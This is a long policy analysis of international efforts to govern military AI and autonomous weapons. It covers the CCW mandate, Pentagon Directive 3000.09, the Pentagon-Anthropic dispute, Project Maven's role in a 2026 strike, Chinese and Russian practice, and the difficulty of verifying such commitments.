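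The argument that existing law already covers autonomous weapons is stronger than Russia's use of it might suggest. The law forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that cannot distinguish them from soldiers, whatever the weapon, so a general who launches an autonomous weapon that cannot tell them apart breaks the law without any new treaty. Most governments at the conference replied that the drafters of these rules assumed people would make the decisions. Someone has to judge whether an attacker took feasible precautions and whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive. If nobody knows which target the weapon will choose, or when, it is unclear who makes those judgements. Existing law may contain an answer, but states disagree on what it is, which is a good reason to write it down.

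China's position is harder to establish. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, an early Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of quick, binding rules. In September, Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work on the subject, had listed the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations. China is on neither list, although neither list is presented as complete.

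Papers that China submitted to the CCW in 2018 and 2022 help to explain why. China has said it would support banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and it lists five features of such weapons: they are lethal, operate without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon seems to need all five to qualify, so a working off switch would be enough to exempt it. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five. China can therefore support a binding ban in principle with very little effect on its own programmes, and leave the United States and Russia to oppose a wider one.

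On the other side, seven states led the campaign for a binding protocol: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That is higher than the August figure, but the August count was narrower because it concerned only negotiating on one particular text.

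Three of the seven leaders (Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand) are not among the 45 endorsers of the REAIM text. Türkiye endorsed it, although it opposes any binding instrument on autonomous weapons. So a state's endorsement of a political text does not reliably show whether it would accept a legal limit. Some governments may even find a voluntary text attractive as a substitute for a legal limit.

### A two-year mandate and two readings of it

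The conference ended after 4 a.m. on the Saturday. Diplomats told Reuters that delegates had spent hours of the night arguing over a handful of words (The News International, *'Killer robots'*, 2026). The delegates gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. They left the choice between a binding protocol and a nonbinding framework until the end.

Treaty supporters got a much shorter timetable than the American one. The United States kept open a nonbinding result, and every member kept its veto. The main change from the previous mandate is that the group will draft an instrument rather than just elements of one.

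Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the talks, defended the result. Its foreign ministry called it a "significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament", as quoted in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Thöni told reporters that diplomacy could still produce concrete results in a divided world. Swiss officials said the consensus rule had made an immediate mandate for a treaty impossible.

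The Red Cross judged the same outcome a failure, regretting that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument (ICRC, 2026). Van Rooijen said the delay put civilians at risk. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse".

The Swiss presidency and the Red Cross disagree mostly because the Swiss compared the result with what the United States and Russia would have accepted that week, which makes it look good, while the Red Cross compared it with what it thinks the weapons require. The UN secretary-general had asked for a binding instrument by the end of 2026, and the talks are at least two years behind that deadline. The Swiss description is somewhat too positive, since after more than ten years the members have agreed to draft a document, and any one of them can still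 block it or prevent it from having legal force.

### A weak text with the great powers, or a strong one without them

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that supporters of a treaty should be ready to negotiate outside the CCW. States have done this twice before, over landmines and cluster munitions, and each time produced a treaty within about two years. The choice is harder with autonomous weapons because the states building the most advanced systems would probably stay out of a new treaty.

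Wollenmann makes a diplomatic case for staying in the CCW, telling WOZ that it is one of the last places where the United States, China and Russia still work together on humanitarian law, and that this cooperation has value in itself. Giacomo Persi Paoli, also of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, told Reuters in 2024 that "going too fast, too soon" with REAIM could lead many countries not to engage.

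The history of landmines offers stronger evidence. Hegseth's 2025 memo dropped stricter American policies but kept to the CCW's amended mines protocol. States had strengthened that protocol in 1996, more than fifteen years after writing the original, which shows that a weak rule can be made stronger later.

If the great powers accepted a text, they also could not use the excuse that they had never agreed to it, as the United States has been able to do with the landmine ban since 1997. Customary law gives particular weight to the states most involved in an activity, so a modest rule that those states accept could count for more in law than an ambitious one they have not accepted.

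All of this supports a weak binding text more than a weak nonbinding one. Hegseth kept the mines protocol because it was legally binding. But Russia belongs to the same protocol and has laid mines across Ukraine, so binding law does not guarantee restraint.

The first argument for leaving the CCW is that a few states can control the text. Two years before the review conference, Varella (2024) complained in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* of a "minority rule" in the expert group. Even if 98 states want a binding instrument or are open to one, consensus lets the few that oppose it veto any sentence. The resulting text may be so loose that it does harm, because armies could defend their conduct by citing a protocol that required only "appropriate" control. Opponents of the failed CCW protocol on cluster munitions had the same fear in 2011.

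A strong treaty would also give governments, campaigners and investors a clear standard to cite. It would bind some military allies of the United States, such as Belgium, a NATO member and one of the seven leading states. American commanders might then have to plan around allies who could not help with certain systems, as they have with landmines. The treaty would have only a limited effect on non-members, but the CCW has so far required even less of them.

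Supporters could depart from the earlier treaties by taking a text to the General Assembly for a vote, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did in 2013. That would keep the great powers in the negotiations without giving them a veto. But this worked in 2013 partly because the United States wanted the text, and it would probably vote against one on autonomous weapons.

For now, the supporters have reason to try the new mandate, because two years is short and the threat of leaving is most useful while the talks continue. Delay does have a drawback, since armies become more reluctant to give up a weapon once they have bought it and trained with it. But by the end of 2028 the supporters will at least have a text to judge. If it obliges the United States, China or Russia to do anything that existing law and their own policies do not already require, it may be worth having even in a weak form.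 Otherwise, the other states would lose very little by writing their own text.

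## Do the armed forces of the great powers act on the military AI principles?

The summit texts and the Political Declaration share four principles to look for in military practice: people remain responsible for the use of force, lawyers review new weapons, engineers test them, and operators learn how they work and where they fail. A government's vote in New York or its refusal in A Coruña shows little about how its soldiers use AI.

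Legal review of new weapons is much older than the military AI principles. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful before they adopt it. China and Russia are parties, and although the United States is not, the Pentagon reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. An army that reviews an AI-enabled weapon is conforming to the AI principles, but probably not because of them.

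### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a version from 2012. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". American allies use similar language. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

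The officials responsible for a weapon must first classify it as autonomous or semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A drone sent against a particular column of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, but one sent to hunt for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model does not count as a specific group.

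Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials at two stages.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design allows it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, training and procedures allow it |
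| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have covered realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |
| Training | No separate requirement | Operators and commanders have training on the weapon's limits |

At the first stage, the officials also check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input. The weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, targets or setting change substantially. Once it is in service, commanders may use it only in ways that match its testing and approval and its operators' training.

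The senior reviews are not required for some weapons, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in urgent cases. The waiver clause does not cover the armed services' separate duties to test a weapon and review its legality. The defence act for 2026 provides for notification of waivers, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

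Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 revision of the directive, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. The directive also does not cover cyber weapons, systems that are not themselves weapons, or mines, which go off without a person selecting the target.

On paper, the directive covers all four principles in more detail than any REAIM text. The Pentagon issued it three weeks before the first REAIM summit, so those texts cannot have caused it.

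### Whether the directive is still in force

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, and no revised version appears to be public. An order to update a directive does not cancel it, so the 2023 text presumably still applies, unless Hegseth has replaced it without publishing the new version.

The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives mixed evidence of what the update will contain. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and orders new testing methods and a training curriculum. These measures resemble those in the REAIM text, which the administration had rejected four months earlier. The paragraph on accountability makes commanders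 answerable for free speech, privacy and civil liberties, but does not mention responsibility for attacks.

The memorandum also rescinds Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, along with "associated guidance". That guidance included a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove people from decisions critical to launching nuclear weapons. A classified annex to Trump's memorandum may contain a replacement.

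An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a Pentagon directive without asking Congress. Presidents have done the same with landmine policies. Some members of Congress want firmer rules, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Senate bill that would write some requirements for testing and incident reports into law, though the bill, too, leaves human judgment undefined.

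### How well the Pentagon follows its own rules

The best public evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reported in October 2026 on the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with this plan. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, four years after the Pentagon adopted the plan. The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials also acknowledged that weapons and other AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

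The working council for responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the GAO that they had been busy with other work, such as guidance on generative AI. The gap began while Biden was still president, within months after his government endorsed the 2024 summit text.

Nobody outside the government can check whether the senior reviews work. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The public therefore does not know which weapons the officials have approved or rejected, or what the tests found.

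The department's priorities have meanwhile shifted towards speed. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that promised to make the armed forces an "AI-first warfighting force". One of its projects, Swarm Forge, is a competition to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI, according to Shephard Media's *US pledges to become "AI-first warfighting force"*. The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where the department should remove "blockers". It also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is not set by statute, but it allows only the deputy secretary to waive its senior reviews. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, issued under Hegseth's, also tells leaders to "dismantle barriers".

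Hegseth also plans a separate Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin work by October 2027. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers to the command if Congress does not grant the ones it needs.

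The Pentagon may still test its weapons, since armies want weapons that hit the right target. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI is much the same thing as AI that works. Because the Pentagon would test its weapons to some extent even without an international principle, the tests are weak evidence of a norm.

### The dispute with Anthropic

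Hegseth's strategy also required AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was already using, refused to drop its bans on using them for mass surveillance within the United States or in fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic objected to the weapons on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the statement and adds that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any comparable model in an autonomous weapon. The dispute was therefore about something the department might do later.

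The Pentagon said it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, and that surveillance of that kind was already illegal. It objected to a private company deciding how the armed forces may operate. Trump's June memorandum makes this position official policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, restrict its use or materially change it without approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Exceptions can last up to a year.

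This concern is reasonable because a commander who depends on a system during a war needs to know that the supplier will not switch it off, and because voters can remove a president but not a company's board. Anthropic could answer that it was offering a product with stated limits, which the government was free not to buy.

Besides declining to buy, the government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the measures "unprecedented coercive actions". Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

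Part of the argument was about what terms mean. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon's definitions need an update because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. Anthropic objected to *fully* autonomous weapons, which is not a category in Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, a weapon can count as autonomous even when a supervisor can stop it.

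"Any lawful use" is also a looser standard than the directive. No treaty or American statute bans autonomous weapons as such, so a weapon could be lawful without having passed the Pentagon's senior reviews. Amodei's argument fits the directive, which requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as intended. If the models are as unreliable as Amodei believes, honest reviewers should reject them for autonomous weapons, and the company's restriction would not limit the Pentagon for now. By insisting that the company remove the restriction, the Pentagon left the decision entirely to an internal process that outsiders cannot inspect.

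### Maven and the school in Minab

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to use AI to analyse drone video. It grew into a system, built mainly by the software company Palantir, that combines data from many sensors, suggests targets and helps staff pass them to the units that attack. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that an American army corps using the system needed about 20 people for targeting work that took roughly 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

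The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, about three weeks after the A Coruña summit. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). If ten teams had divided the targets evenly and worked without a break, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. They may have had much longer, because planners prepare many targets before a war starts. One cannot conclude from the pace that the targets were checked too little without knowing how many people checked them and when.

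One strike hit a school in the southern city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. Newsweek reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation.

Maven's support for the campaign is well documented, but it is not publicly established whether the system proposed the school as a target or gave it a high priority. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, despite the dispute. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Palantir and Anthropic both have an interest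 in the answer, and the Pentagon, which is best placed to know, has not published one.

The explanations are also compatible. If a database still listed the school as a military building, the original mistake was probably human, and software could have passed it on. A person who approved the strike would then have satisfied a rule requiring human judgment without catching the mistake. Catching it would have required someone with the time and the habit of checking how old the information was. Heavy reliance on software could weaken that habit even if the software worked as designed.

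Directive 3000.09 probably does not govern this use of Maven, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. Software that helps choose 1,000 targets a day for human approval may therefore need no senior approvals, while a drone that chooses its own target may need six. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the directive to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system.

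The summit texts do cover such software, and the record-keeping called for in the 2026 text would help to explain a strike like the one at Minab. The Pentagon may well have such records, but while it stays silent, the public can't learn who, or what, put the school on the list.

### What endorsement changed in American practice

American rules conform to all four principles, but as far as public evidence shows, American practice conforms only partly. The Defense Department has directives, reviews and tests, but it also has empty posts, unfinished plans and a large gap in its coverage of targeting software. There is very little evidence that the international texts caused any of this. The United States has influenced the norm on military AI more than it has been influenced by it. The Pentagon wrote its first directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, before governments had begun formal talks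 on them, and American diplomats then promoted American policy abroad.

Endorsing the texts had no visible effect on the armed forces, and refusing to endorse one has had none so far. The push for speed began in January 2026, a month before the refusal, and both came from the same change of government. If the president had endorsed the A Coruña text but kept the rest of his policy, the armed forces would probably have acted much the same.

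### China

China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Its commitments are in papers written for other governments. The most detailed, which it submitted to the CCW in December 2021, asks states to keep weapon systems under human control and make sure people can halt them at any time. It also says humans must bear ultimate responsibility and calls for safety assessments, operator training and compliance with humanitarian law. The paper contained most of the REAIM principles more than a year before the first REAIM summit. But it is addressed to all countries, and outsiders do not know what orders, if any, apply it to the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

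Procurement records show more about what the PLA wants. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined 343 AI-related contracts from 2020 and found that the PLA was buying AI for purposes including intelligence analysis, maintenance, navigation and target recognition. In October 2025 Reuters found about a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also found research and patents on drone swarms and robot dogs.

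The procurement records show that China is pursuing many of the capabilities the principles are meant to govern, but almost nothing about how it governs them. A contract for target-recognition software, for example, does not show whether an officer has to confirm the target. A tender is even weaker evidence, because the unit that issued it may never have received a working product.

Chinese military writing gives some indirect evidence on testing. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed journal articles by Chinese defence experts and found many of them worried that AI systems were hard to trust and that the army lacked good data and adequate ways to test the systems. These writers have a military reason for caution, since a commander cannot rely on an unpredictable weapon. The Chinese Communist Party also has a political reason to keep armed machines under firm control,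 because it does not want force used without its permission. Either motive could produce careful practice without an international norm, but neither guarantees that civilians will be protected.

China also has no recent battlefield record to compare with the papers. Its declared policy conforms to most of the principles, but its practice is unknown. Its published rules and its purchases did not visibly change after it endorsed the 2023 summit text or after it refused the later ones. This evidence is too limited to show whether the norm influenced China.

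### Russia

In 2022 Russia's defence ministry adopted a policy document on AI in weapons, which Russian diplomats have described in papers for the CCW. Russia accepts that people should remain responsible and that weapons must comply with existing law, but it insists that each state should decide what human control involves. Such control might mean limiting a weapon's targets, operating area or running time, or letting an operator intervene. In a UN debate in May 2023 a Russian diplomat said that many delegations gave priority to human control, but that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

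The war in Ukraine gives Russia a strong reason to reduce that control. Electronic jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last seconds of an attack. Software that can finish the attack without the pilot solves this problem. By the American definition, a drone with such software is still semi-autonomous if the pilot has already chosen the target, but autonomous if it searches for a target itself.

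Russia appears to have fielded at least one drone that can choose its own targets. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, which it said could find and select targets using AI. Captured examples carried a computing module from the American chip company Nvidia. The agency belongs to a country at war with Russia, so its account may be biased, but physical parts are harder to fake than a description. The module indicates what the drone might be able to do, but not how often its crew lets it choose targets or which targets it may choose. Ukraine is developing similar technology for the same reason, so the pressure to build it does not depend on a government's attitude to the principles.

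A rule requiring human control protects civilians only if the human intends to obey the law, so it would not have prevented some of Russia's worst conduct. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone units had deliberately attacked civilians in and around Kherson. The pilots could see their victims through the drones' cameras.

Russia has published nothing that would let an outsider check its legal reviews, test results or operator training. It accepts human responsibility in general terms in its doctrine. Its conduct in Ukraine breaks the law that the AI principles are supposed to uphold, whether or not AI is involved. There is no sign that the principles have influenced its armed forces. Because Russia endorsed none of the summit texts, its conduct can't show whether endorsing them changes what a state does.

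### Can practice rewrite the norm?

Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, argue that armed forces help create norms as well as follow them. Norms come partly from negotiations and partly from the way armed forces design, test and use weapons. If commanders repeatedly accept a certain amount of human control, that amount comes to seem normal, and then sufficient. This can happen without any government announcing a new rule or even noticing that it has adopted one.

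Air defence shows how this can happen. Missiles arrive too quickly for people to calculate an interception, so engineers automated the calculation, and later more of the decision. The operator's job shrank to watching a screen and occasionally stopping the machine. *Meaning-less human control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) studied 28 air defence systems and found that operators often lacked the time or the understanding to question what the system proposed. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft over Iraq and Kuwait, killing three airmen, but armies kept the systems because they still needed to stop missiles.

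Directive 3000.09 partly supports this. Its exemption for supervised defensive systems covers the kinds of weapons that navies and air defence units had used for decades. The exemption is sensible, since a ship's crew has no time to deliberate over an incoming missile, and the reviews happen long before a battle in any case. But the Pentagon took much of the existing practice as given and wrote stricter rules for later weapons, rather than first deciding how much human control was appropriate and then examining its air defences.

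The same could happen with targeting software. If the Pentagon never explains what went wrong at Minab and changes nothing, later commanders will regard the amount of checking its staff did in February as adequate. An army that tries to match the American pace will have to check its targets about as quickly. Governments could accept this and still truthfully say that a human approves every strike.

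Formal rules can overturn settled practice. Officers regarded laying antipersonnel mines as a normal part of warfare until the Mine Ban Treaty made it unacceptable in most countries. Bode's later work also treats public debate as a source of norms alongside military practice, so the theory does not imply that diplomacy is futile.

But mines leave visible evidence. With targeting software, the problem lies in the few minutes a staff officer spends reviewing a recommendation. A legislature that wants to set a minimum standard for that review has to know what happens during it.

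Diplomacy is also slow. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, fear that governments will negotiate policies that no longer fit the technology, while armies deploy it under a "patchwork of haphazard policies", or none. They want REAIM's smaller members to continue without the great powers and use the summits to share working methods. If Bode and Huelss are right, sharing methods could matter more than the wording of the next declaration because it would influence practice directly, though mainly in armies other than the three that lead in military AI.

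The revised Directive 3000.09 will be useful evidence if the Pentagon publishes it. An update that brings targeting software under review would extend the formal rule to tools the military already uses. But if the update defines "appropriate" human judgment as whatever the commands did in Iran, the Pentagon will have changed the rule to fit existing practice.

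## Do lessons from weapons treaties hold for nonbinding commitments about software?

The treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and the arms trade create legal duties and cover weapons that people can count. The commitments on military AI are political promises about how armed forces use software. Either difference could make the treaty record a poor guide to the AI commitments.

### Mines and software as objects of a rule

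Great powers outside the landmine and cluster munition bans have followed most closely the rules whose violation others could see. By that standard, human control over a strike is a poor subject for a norm, because most of the evidence is on the attacker's own computers. Even captured wreckage, like that of the Russian V2U, shows only what a drone could do. When violations are hard to see, outsiders are less likely to conform. They also gain less from conforming, since a government that keeps its officers in charge cannot easily prove it.

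The Mine Ban Treaty defines an antipersonnel mine as one designed to be set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The AI texts call for "appropriate" human involvement, a standard that nearly any practice satisfies. Outsiders are therefore more likely to conform to it, but their conformity involves little restraint. Since 2021 the Red Cross has proposed a clearer rule, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Great powers would follow that rule less readily, because it would prohibit something they may want to do.

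Military software carries less stigma than landmines, so states that haven't joined a commitment on it are less likely to conform to it. Campaigners against mines could show the public children who had lost legs, but a death caused by a badly checked target list looks much like one caused by an ordinary human mistake. Armies can also argue, sometimes correctly, that software makes attacks more accurate. Still, an Ipsos poll for Stop Killer Robots, published in 2021, found that 61 percent of respondents in 28 countries opposed autonomous weapons.

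Most of the principles will probably also be harder to uphold than the mine ban because AI has more military value than mines. Several of the commanders who advised against leaving the ban had thought mines did little that other weapons could not do. Few officers would say that of AI, which can speed up intelligence, air defence and targeting. Limiting that speed would put an army at a disadvantage if its enemy did not observe the same limit. A duty to test is the exception, since armies want reliable weapons anyway.

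Antipersonnel mines have no civilian use, so banning them doesn't affect farmers or factories. A language model can summarise both invoices and intelligence reports, and no government will ban it to prevent the second use. Toxic chemicals also have civilian uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention bans them according to their purpose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how the Convention's inspectors sort dual-use substances by their potential for misuse, audit declarations and test samples. Civilian uses thus make it harder to check whether non-signatories conform to a norm, and make conformity somewhat less likely, but they don't rule out a norm. They may also help with drafting one. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) points out that commercial testing standards are already partly public,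 so governments can cite them more easily than classified programmes.

An army that has destroyed its mines needs money and factories to replace them, but an army that requires an operator to confirm each target can remove that requirement with a software update, making an inspection done the day before worthless. Continued conformity is less likely when a commitment is this easy to reverse. Perry World House argues that the pace of AI matters less than the pace at which armed forces can absorb it, which is slow enough for an agreement made now to stay relevant for years. This argument is persuasive for new capabilities, which need new training and doctrine, but less persuasive for removing a confirmation step from a weapon already in service, which takes little training.

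### What inspectors could detect

Arms inspectors have usually measured physical things. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20, which looked from outside like the permitted SS-25. The two carried different numbers of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites this example to argue that AI has no equivalent measurement. The closest is interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal components, but its methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

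Better interpretability would still leave much of the problem unsolved, because an inspector could understand every part of the network without knowing the conditions that human control depends on. These include what the operator sees on screen, how many targets are in the queue, and what happens to an officer who keeps rejecting them.

Most current proposals for verification concern large data centres. Inspectors could visit these now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but visits are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, and are not yet feasible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes identifying the models, data and code that a large facility used, then running agreed tests on them.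 This might enforce a rule against training the largest models on weapons data. But the same study warns that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military uses, which would include recognising tanks.

Another proposal builds the check into the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that civilian chips could block training on certain dangerous biological data. More speculatively, a chip might detect that it was running a military drone and lock itself. Armies with an alternative would avoid buying such chips, so the lock would mostly stop armed groups and states that depend on imports. The study also accepts that some high-risk military uses may not involve a site that is easy to detect.

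*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspections of military production sites, aimed at especially powerful new weapons, are two to four years from being feasible, and that political will and secrecy are likely to be large obstacles. The history of the chemical weapons treaty also suggests that these obstacles are large, since no member demanded a surprise inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, even though members may demand one at any site they suspect.

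An older proposal comes closer to checking human control itself. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that armies keep a sealed record of every engagement and deposit a cryptographic hash of it with an international body. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The army would keep the record secret unless investigators asked about a particular strike. It would then hand over that record, and they would check that it still matched the code. This would expose a record altered after the event, but it would not detect a strike that nobody logged. The record could show that an officer pressed "approve" after four seconds, but not whether the officer had thought about it. Investigators could still have used the method to answer some of the questions about Minab. An army would have to agree to it beforehand, and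 none has.

### Why governments choose promises over treaties

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes how hard an agreement is along three dimensions: obligation (whether it is legally binding), precision (how exactly it defines what it requires) and delegation (whether a court or other third party may interpret and apply it). An agreement becomes softer as any of the three weakens. The Mine Ban Treaty is binding and precise but delegates little. The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) is also binding, but its central standard is vague. The REAIM texts are soft on every dimension, so they differ from the ATT mainly in obligation.

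Governments accept hard law when they want other states' promises to be credible. In return, they accept slow bargaining and lose freedom of action, and Abbott and Snidal expect that loss to be greatest in matters of national security. Soft law is quicker to negotiate and restricts governments less. It also lets them learn about an uncertain subject before they fix the rules, and helps strong and weak states compromise. Nearly all of these reasons for choosing soft law apply to military AI.

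Refusing a political promise can be stronger evidence that a government does not intend to comply than refusing a treaty. A government may refuse a treaty because its legislature would never ratify it or because it fears lawsuits, and neither reason applies to a political promise. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 100 governments intend to comply with a text and 50 do not. If the text is a treaty, 30 of the first group and 5 of the second might join. Of the 65 that stay out, 45 (69 percent) do not intend to comply. If the text is a political promise, 45 of the first group and 30 of the second might endorse it. Of the 25 that refuse, 20 (80 percent) do not intend to comply. Endorsing the promise is also much weaker evidence of an intent to comply than joining the treaty, since 60 percent of the endorsers intend to comply, compared with 86 percent of the governments that join the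 treaty.

But a promise is also easy to refuse. If 10 more of the well-intentioned governments stayed away because they disliked the host or the forum, the share of refusers with bad intentions would fall to 57 percent, and a refusal would be almost no evidence of a government's intentions. Recent American behaviour looks somewhat like this. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States voted in November 2025 against a resolution on military AI similar to one it had supported a year earlier. The new one authorised a three-day meeting of states. American diplomats said the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" for the technology, which is not an objection to the conduct it recommended.

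### Three earlier promises

In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. One is that states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. On 23 December the UN General Assembly, without a vote, called on every state to be guided by the norms. The same day, hackers cut the power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and over NotPetya, a destructive program that spread worldwide from Ukraine in 2017 and caused damage that the White House put at $10 billion.

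Russia denies responsibility. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had hidden for years in the networks of American utilities, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a war. China also denies this, and the norm does not clearly cover break-ins that have not yet caused damage. All UN members, including Russia and China, had reaffirmed the 11 norms in 2021. Governments that deny a breach are at least not rejecting the rule, but denial carries little risk when proof takes five years.

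A narrower promise made the same year was followed by better results at first. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets through hacking to help their companies. The security firm FireEye then reported a steep fall in Chinese intrusions, but said the fall began in mid-2014, before the agreement. The early improvement may therefore have had other causes, as with states that began to comply with the International Monetary Fund's rules on payments before accepting them. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

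The pledge on anti-satellite missiles covers something much easier to see. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of missiles launched from the earth at satellites. Such a test scatters debris that radar stations in many countries can track, and a Russian test five months earlier had produced more than 1,500 trackable pieces. That December, 155 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject, while Russia and China voted against it. They said they wanted a binding treaty on weapons in space, and complained that the pledge left American missiles in place. The complaint is fair, since the United States had already shown in 2008 that it could destroy a satellite and gave up only further destructive tests.

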